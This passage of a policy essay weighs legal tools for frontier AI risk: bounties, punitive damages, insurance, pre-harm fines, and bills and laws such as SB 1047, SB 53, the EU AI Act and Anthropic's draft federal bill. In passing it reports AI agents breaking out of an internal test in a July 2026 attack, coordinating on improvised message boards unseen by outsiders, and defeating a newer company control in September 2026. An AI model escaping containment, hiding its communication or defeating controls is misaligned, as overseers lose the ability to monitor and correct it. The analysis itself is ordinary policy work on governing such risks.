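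Hanson would make insurance compulsory and use prison only for people without it. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory, because few people would ever be at risk of such a fine. It proposes prison for offenders who cannot pay.

Paying informers works reasonably well in some areas of American law. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive a similar share under the False Claims Act. Extinction Bounties cites both as evidence that rewards can break organised secrecy. A bounty might have helped in the months before the July attack, when OpenAI researchers knew about the agents' improvised message boards but outsiders did not.

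Bounties can reward false evidence. In eighteenth-century London, a gang led by Stephen MacDaniel drew people into robberies or framed them for crimes, then collected the official rewards when they were convicted, and some of them were hanged. Another fear is that bounty hunters would be violent. In *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers*, Hanson answers that people used bounty hunters for centuries in Rome and England, and that they mostly collected evidence and went to court.

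A dishonest employee might likewise start a prohibited training run and report her colleagues for it. An honest one who noticed such a run might wait to report it, because the fine grows every day and her reward would grow with it. A bounty hunter might also turn to blackmail and accept $500,000 to keep quiet about a $1 million offence, and the project would continue. American whistleblower programmes limit some of these dangers because an agency or a court examines each claim and can reduce the reward of anyone who took part in the wrongdoing.

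*The Goal* treats distrust among colleagues as an advantage. It might be one against a criminal gang, but an engineer who found a hole in a test environment might tell nobody if any of her colleagues could get rich by reporting her. The site also proposes leaving the definition of a prohibited project "a little fuzzy". This is a serious flaw in a scheme that could bankrupt or imprison people, because bounty hunters would have an incentive to report harmless research to see whether it fits the definition.

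### Who estimates the probability?

Every proposal that tries to match a charge to the risk needs somebody to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

| Proposal | Who pays, and when | Who estimates the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for near misses | The developer, after a small accident | A jury, with help from experts |
| Foom liability | The owner of the AI system, after a small accident | Nobody directly, though legislators choose the formula |
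| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | An insurer, but only for losses it might have to pay |
| Apocalypse insurance | The developer, before any accident | Whoever sets the price |
| Shared residual liability | Rival developers, after a catastrophe | A formula based on size, and the rivals themselves |
| Fine-insured bounties | The offender or its insurer, when somebody proves the offence | Whoever sets the fine |

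Weil would have experts for each side argue before the jury. They could use tests of the model to estimate the probability that it was capable of a particular kind of catastrophe, and the probability that it would cause one if it was capable. If those probabilities were 5% and 0.1%, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, it would add $50 million to N. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it when training or releasing the system.

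Those experts could easily give very different estimates. Friedman reports a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, while the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50%. These figures are for AI in general, but a court would need one for a single system. If one witness put the chance at one in a billion and another at one in a hundred, the average harm would be $80 million by the first estimate and $800 trillion by the second.

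Weil argues that individual juries can be wrong as long as they are right on average. This fails when the defendant can't pay the larger awards. Suppose the right punitive award is $900 billion, but half of juries award nothing and the other half award $1.8 trillion. The average is correct, but the firm has only $990 billion left after paying the victims of the $10 billion accident, so it would pay $495 billion on average, little more than half of what it should.

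An insurer risks its own money on its estimates, which is a good reason to trust them. Trout finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, because they knew what kind of accident to worry about. They did badly with dangers nobody had thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the pandemic. He would make AI insurers search systematically for new dangers. But an insurer loses no money by underestimating the chance of extinction, so its prices are a poor measure of that risk.

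Rivals probably know more about the risks than insurers or juries do, but they have reasons to exaggerate one another's dangers and play down their own. Whoever priced apocalypse insurance would have the least evidence, because the system would not yet have failed in any way.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk, including ordinary regulation, relies on some estimate of the risk's size, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is true, but some decisions need a much less precise estimate than others. The $2 billion precaution in the example would save society $5 billion even if extinction were impossible, so a legislator could require it without estimating the chance of extinction. At $10 billion, the same precaution would be worthwhile only if the chance of extinction were more than about one in eight million, and no expert witness could show a jury whether a system's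 risk was above or below that level.

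## Penalties for unsafe conduct before any harm

Police can fine a driver for speeding past a school even if the road is empty. Lawmakers could likewise set safety duties for AI developers and punish any breach, whether or not it causes harm. If a developer skips a safety check and no catastrophe has occurred, the courts can still impose a fine and the developer can still pay it. The penalty therefore meets the survivability requirement, which damages for a catastrophe cannot.

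Such a penalty also needs less proof, because no victim has to trace an agent or show what caused a loss, and it doesn't depend on a victim deciding to sue. But somebody has to discover the breach before the disaster, and an inspection may come too late if a forbidden test causes a catastrophe the next day.

### How large the fine would have to be

The $1 trillion firm in the earlier example could spend $2 billion on a precaution that halves its risk of causing an accident, a catastrophe or human extinction. The precaution would save it only $0.55 billion in liability, so the firm would not take it. If the law required the precaution, the expected fine for skipping it would have to be at least $1.45 billion to make up the difference.

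| Chance that inspectors discover the breach | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.45 billion |
| 50% | $2.9 billion |
| 10% | $14.5 billion |
| 1% | $145 billion |

The firm could pay any of these fines, whereas punitive damages for a near miss came to about $800 trillion once they included the risk of extinction. A fine also gives the firm a reason to take a precaution that reduces only the risk of extinction, which lawsuits would never do. If that precaution cost $2 billion and inspectors caught half of all breaches, a $4 billion fine would be enough to make it worth taking.

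The size of the fine depends on the cost of complying and the chance of discovery, both of which are easier to estimate than the chance of extinction. Legislators may still need to consider the chance of extinction when deciding whether the precaution is worth requiring.

A government can also order a developer to stop an unsafe test or release. The order would work even if the developer doubts the danger, provided it obeys.

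### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that help decide whether to regulate a risk in advance or rely on liability after harm occurs: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the answers depend on the size of the harm.

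| Factor | A break-in like the one in July 2026 | A catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The developer knows more, which favours liability | The developer knows its models better, but nobody has seen such an accident |
| Ability to pay | A large developer can pay, which favours liability | No developer could pay, which favours regulation |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Considerable, since Hugging Face did not sue, which favours regulation | Certain if no court remains, which favours regulation |
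| Cost of running the system | Courts are needed only after a harm, which favours liability | Inspecting a few large developers costs little compared with the harm |

There is therefore a reasonable case for making liability the main tool for ordinary harms, although the difficulty of tracing agents weakens it. The case for regulation is much stronger for catastrophes. The main argument for relying on liability instead is that developers know more than regulators, but this argument is weaker than it seems because a developer that would never have to pay for a catastrophe has little financial reason to use that knowledge.

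Governments can also combine safety regulation with liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, showed that neither tool alone produces the right amount of care. Regulators lack full information, so a single standard will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability is too weak when firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. A regulator could require precautions that make sense for nearly every AI developer, and the threat of damages would give developers a reason to do more if they know their model is unusually dangerous.

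### The fight over SB 1047

California came close to adopting such a combination in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The July version would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol, including enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. Developers would also have had to consider guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The state could have sued for large penalties before any harm occurred, and a court could have ordered a developer to delete its model.

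In a letter to the chair of an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) argued that AI safety was too new for anyone to know the best practices. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, and applying it to a product launch had still revealed many ambiguities. State officials with no experience of building AI models might require the wrong things. Anthropic instead proposed that the state require developers to publish a safety protocol without prescribing its contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had misused the model.

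Anthropic wanted to limit enforcement before harm, an approach it called deterrence. The state could still have acted if a developer published no safety protocol, lied about its protocol or failed to follow it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. But a developer could have written a weak protocol, followed it and faced no penalty until a catastrophe was imminent or had happened.

Anthropic claimed as an advantage that its approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". This is a weakness, because the threat of liability deters sceptical developers least, and other people would be in danger too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* singled out the passage on deterrence as especially concerning. Other critics could not see how a company that expected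 catastrophic risks within a few years could oppose giving the government more power to prevent them. Weil's objection, that nobody could hold a company responsible for extinction, applies to the worst of those risks.

Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's amendments. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and limited fines to breaches that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred, and developers had to hire outside auditors. Anthropic (2024) told the governor in August that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain and still worried that the power to seek court orders could lead to overreach. The commentary *Guide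 to SB 1047* called many of the late changes improvements, but said that some of the compromises with Anthropic weakened the bill's protections.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was objecting to the bill's design rather than to enforcement before harm.

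### The rules that became law

A year later, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, citing lessons from SB 1047. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the EU AI Act has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Main duties | What counts as a breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish reports on new models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Missing or false documents, an unreported incident, or departing from the framework | $1 million per violation |
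| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Similar breaches | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents | An intentional or negligent breach, or refusing the European Commission information or access | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

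Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's duties but makes a breach easier to discover. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that large developers in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year and give it whatever material it reasonably needs. The auditor's report must describe any important departures from the law's requirements. The state's attorney general can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

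The state laws mostly punish developers for breaking their own promises. A developer that promises to test every model for hacking ability and then skips a test has broken SB 53, but skipping the test may be legal for a developer that never promised it. Developers therefore have a reason to publish vague frameworks. A law with minimum standards would prevent this. All these laws also leave gaps in what developers must report.

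The American fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenues. In August 2026, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes and New York's $3 million in about 40 minutes. A $1 million fine would not persuade the developer in the earlier example to spend $5 million on better containment unless the state proved several violations at once.

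A fine of that size may be enough to make a developer publish a document, because complying costs so little. It is much less likely to make a developer report an embarrassing accident. In an earlier example, a developer expected to save $15 million by hiding $20 million of harm. A $1 million fine with a one-in-four chance of discovery would add only $250,000 to the expected cost of hiding it. Bad publicity may deter more than the fine, and so may the risk that a proven breach would help anyone suing for negligence.

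The European fine would be much larger. If OpenAI earned $40 billion in a year, 3% would be $1.2 billion. That approaches the $1.45 billion fine needed in the example if inspectors catch every breach, but it is less than half the fine needed if they catch one in two. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the developer far more than the fine.

SB 1047 would have allowed larger fines than California's present law, at least for breaches that caused harm or an imminent threat. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat. New York's legislature first approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the amounts that became law. Fines set as a percentage also have the advantage of growing with the companies, while a legislature has to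 keep revising a fixed sum.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted more enforcement before harm occurs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the most advanced models to aircraft in an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He argued that testing by outside experts should be mandatory and that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Anthropic had raised the possibility of this change in 2024, when it told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense within two or three years.

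In the autumn, Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. Anthropic based the bill on a framework that would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

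The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

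These thresholds refer to what a model might do, so the government can act before anyone is hurt, but they are high. The July attack caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so the Department would have had to argue that the next escape could be much worse. Much would depend on what a judge considered foreseeable. A 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $10 billion, ten times the threshold, but a judge might well consider it too remote.

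Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from an official who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons. It also delays action, although federal judges can issue temporary orders quickly. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the order could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. Covering internal use matters because the July attack began in an internal test.

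### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Any law on AI safety will therefore need some Republican votes, and many more if President Trump opposes it.

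Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Obernolte, and may proceed without him. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so developers might no longer have to follow stricter state requirements. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has won a seat in the House and wants fines for breaking independently verified safety standards.

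Crowell & Moring report that the congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for individual employees who deploy an unauthorised AI system or disable its technical safeguards. Prosecutors could charge them before any harm occurred. The bill would need an exception for approved safety tests, since researchers sometimes have to turn off a model's filters to learn what it can do. Khanna would also make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys a civilian population, though this part of the law could not be enforced if the model killed everyone.

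In early December there was still no clear consensus on the main elements of a law or whether it should override state rules, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The leading ideas included mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for compliance

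Some lawmakers would encourage developers to meet safety standards by shielding compliant ones from lawsuits. California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began with strong protection. Its March 2025 version barred anyone from winning damages for injury or property damage caused by an AI system that a private body had certified, except for intentional misconduct. The attorney general would choose the certifying bodies. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one.

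The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that this would remove the incentive to be careful. Its analysis describes a company that puts certified self-driving cars on public roads despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Certifiers competing for customers might also lower their standards.

Opponents included both consumer groups and the industry. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts can already consider a developer's compliance with good standards, so a shield would matter most when the standards were bad. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear.

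The legislature weakened the protection until little remained.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats any claim except one for intentional misconduct |
| After amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took due care, but the claimant can present evidence that it did not |
| Final law, September 2026 | An audit under a recognised standard is relevant to the case but does not decide it |

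Under the final law, no developer has to hire an auditor, and breaking one of the standards does not by itself create liability (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for the "independent verification organizations" that may carry out the assessments. A developer can pay its assessor, and although the payment cannot depend on the result, the developer can choose a friendlier assessor the following year.

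The law does not punish unsafe conduct or prevent a victim from suing. It may still help courts by giving juries a recognised standard for judging whether a developer's containment was reasonable. BSA, a software industry group, opposed even this version as premature.

Other proposals would give developers more protection. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI systems make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them, if the developers disclose enough about how the systems work. OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

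Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse. He argued that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. He may have conflated two requests. Amodei had just asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety with one another, which would not stop anyone from suing over an accident. But some companies have sought protection from damages, and Bessent's objection applies to them.

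Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent returned to the subject a week later and said the government could not absolve the companies of responsibility. That is a good reason to reject a liability shield for ordinary accidents, but safety rules are still needed for disasters that would leave nobody to sue.

### When a shield makes developers more careful

Suppose the precaution that halves all of the $1 trillion firm's risks costs $1 billion instead of $2 billion. Without it, the firm expects to pay $1.1 billion in damages under strict liability. The precaution would save only $0.55 billion, so the firm refuses it. If a certificate required the precaution and protected the firm from all lawsuits, getting certified would save the full $1.1 billion. The firm would then buy the precaution, and the risk of catastrophe would halve.

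But the certified firm would then have no reason to do anything more. Suppose it discovered a $20 million safeguard that would cut the remaining chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.25%. That would save other people $25 million on average. A firm that still had to pay damages would buy the safeguard, but the certified firm would save nothing by doing so. And if the certificate required only $10 million worth of safety documents that reduced no risk, the firm would produce them to protect itself from lawsuits.

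A shield from lawsuits therefore makes developers more careful only if certification requires more precaution than the fear of lawsuits would have produced, and if developers lose the protection when they stop complying. The certifier also has to update its requirements as new dangers appear. A law requiring the same precautions could achieve the same result without taking away anyone's right to sue. The best argument for a shield is political, since developers might accept strict rules they would otherwise oppose if they received protection in return.

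### Who would write the rules?

Developers know more than regulators about their own models, as Anthropic said in 2024. Part of that advantage comes from access, which the law can give to regulators. METR's researchers learned a great deal about the July attack in six days once OpenAI had given them the records. Some precautions also take little inside knowledge to check. For example, an inspector can check whether a dangerous test has a route to the internet without understanding how the model reasons. The knowledge gap matters more when a regulator has to decide whether a new model is safe to release, because it could easily block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

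Rules also become outdated quickly. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk. One response is to put the duty in the statute and let an agency revise the technical details. For example, the statute might require that agents be unable to leave a dangerous test, and the agency would define what currently counts as adequate containment. SB 813 requires regular reviews of this kind for its auditing criteria. The Chamber of Commerce preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts but, by the Chamber's own account, take many years to reach agreement. Controls can fail much sooner than that, as when OpenAI's agents defeated one of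 the company's newer controls in less than two weeks in September 2026.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the industry will write its own rules. Bessent has warned against letting the large AI companies capture their regulator. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, and *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Companies often ask for regulation that burdens smaller competitors. Anthropic's draft is less open to that suspicion, because it would apply only to the largest developers, including Anthropic. Its high thresholds for blocking a model and its override of state laws most deserve scrutiny, since both would limit what governments could do to Anthropic.

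Officials need the companies' technical knowledge, so excluding the companies would not solve the problem. Legislators can limit the damage from a weak federal rule by leaving states free to set stricter requirements and letting victims sue developers that met the federal ones. A company would then gain much less from persuading Congress to set a low standard.
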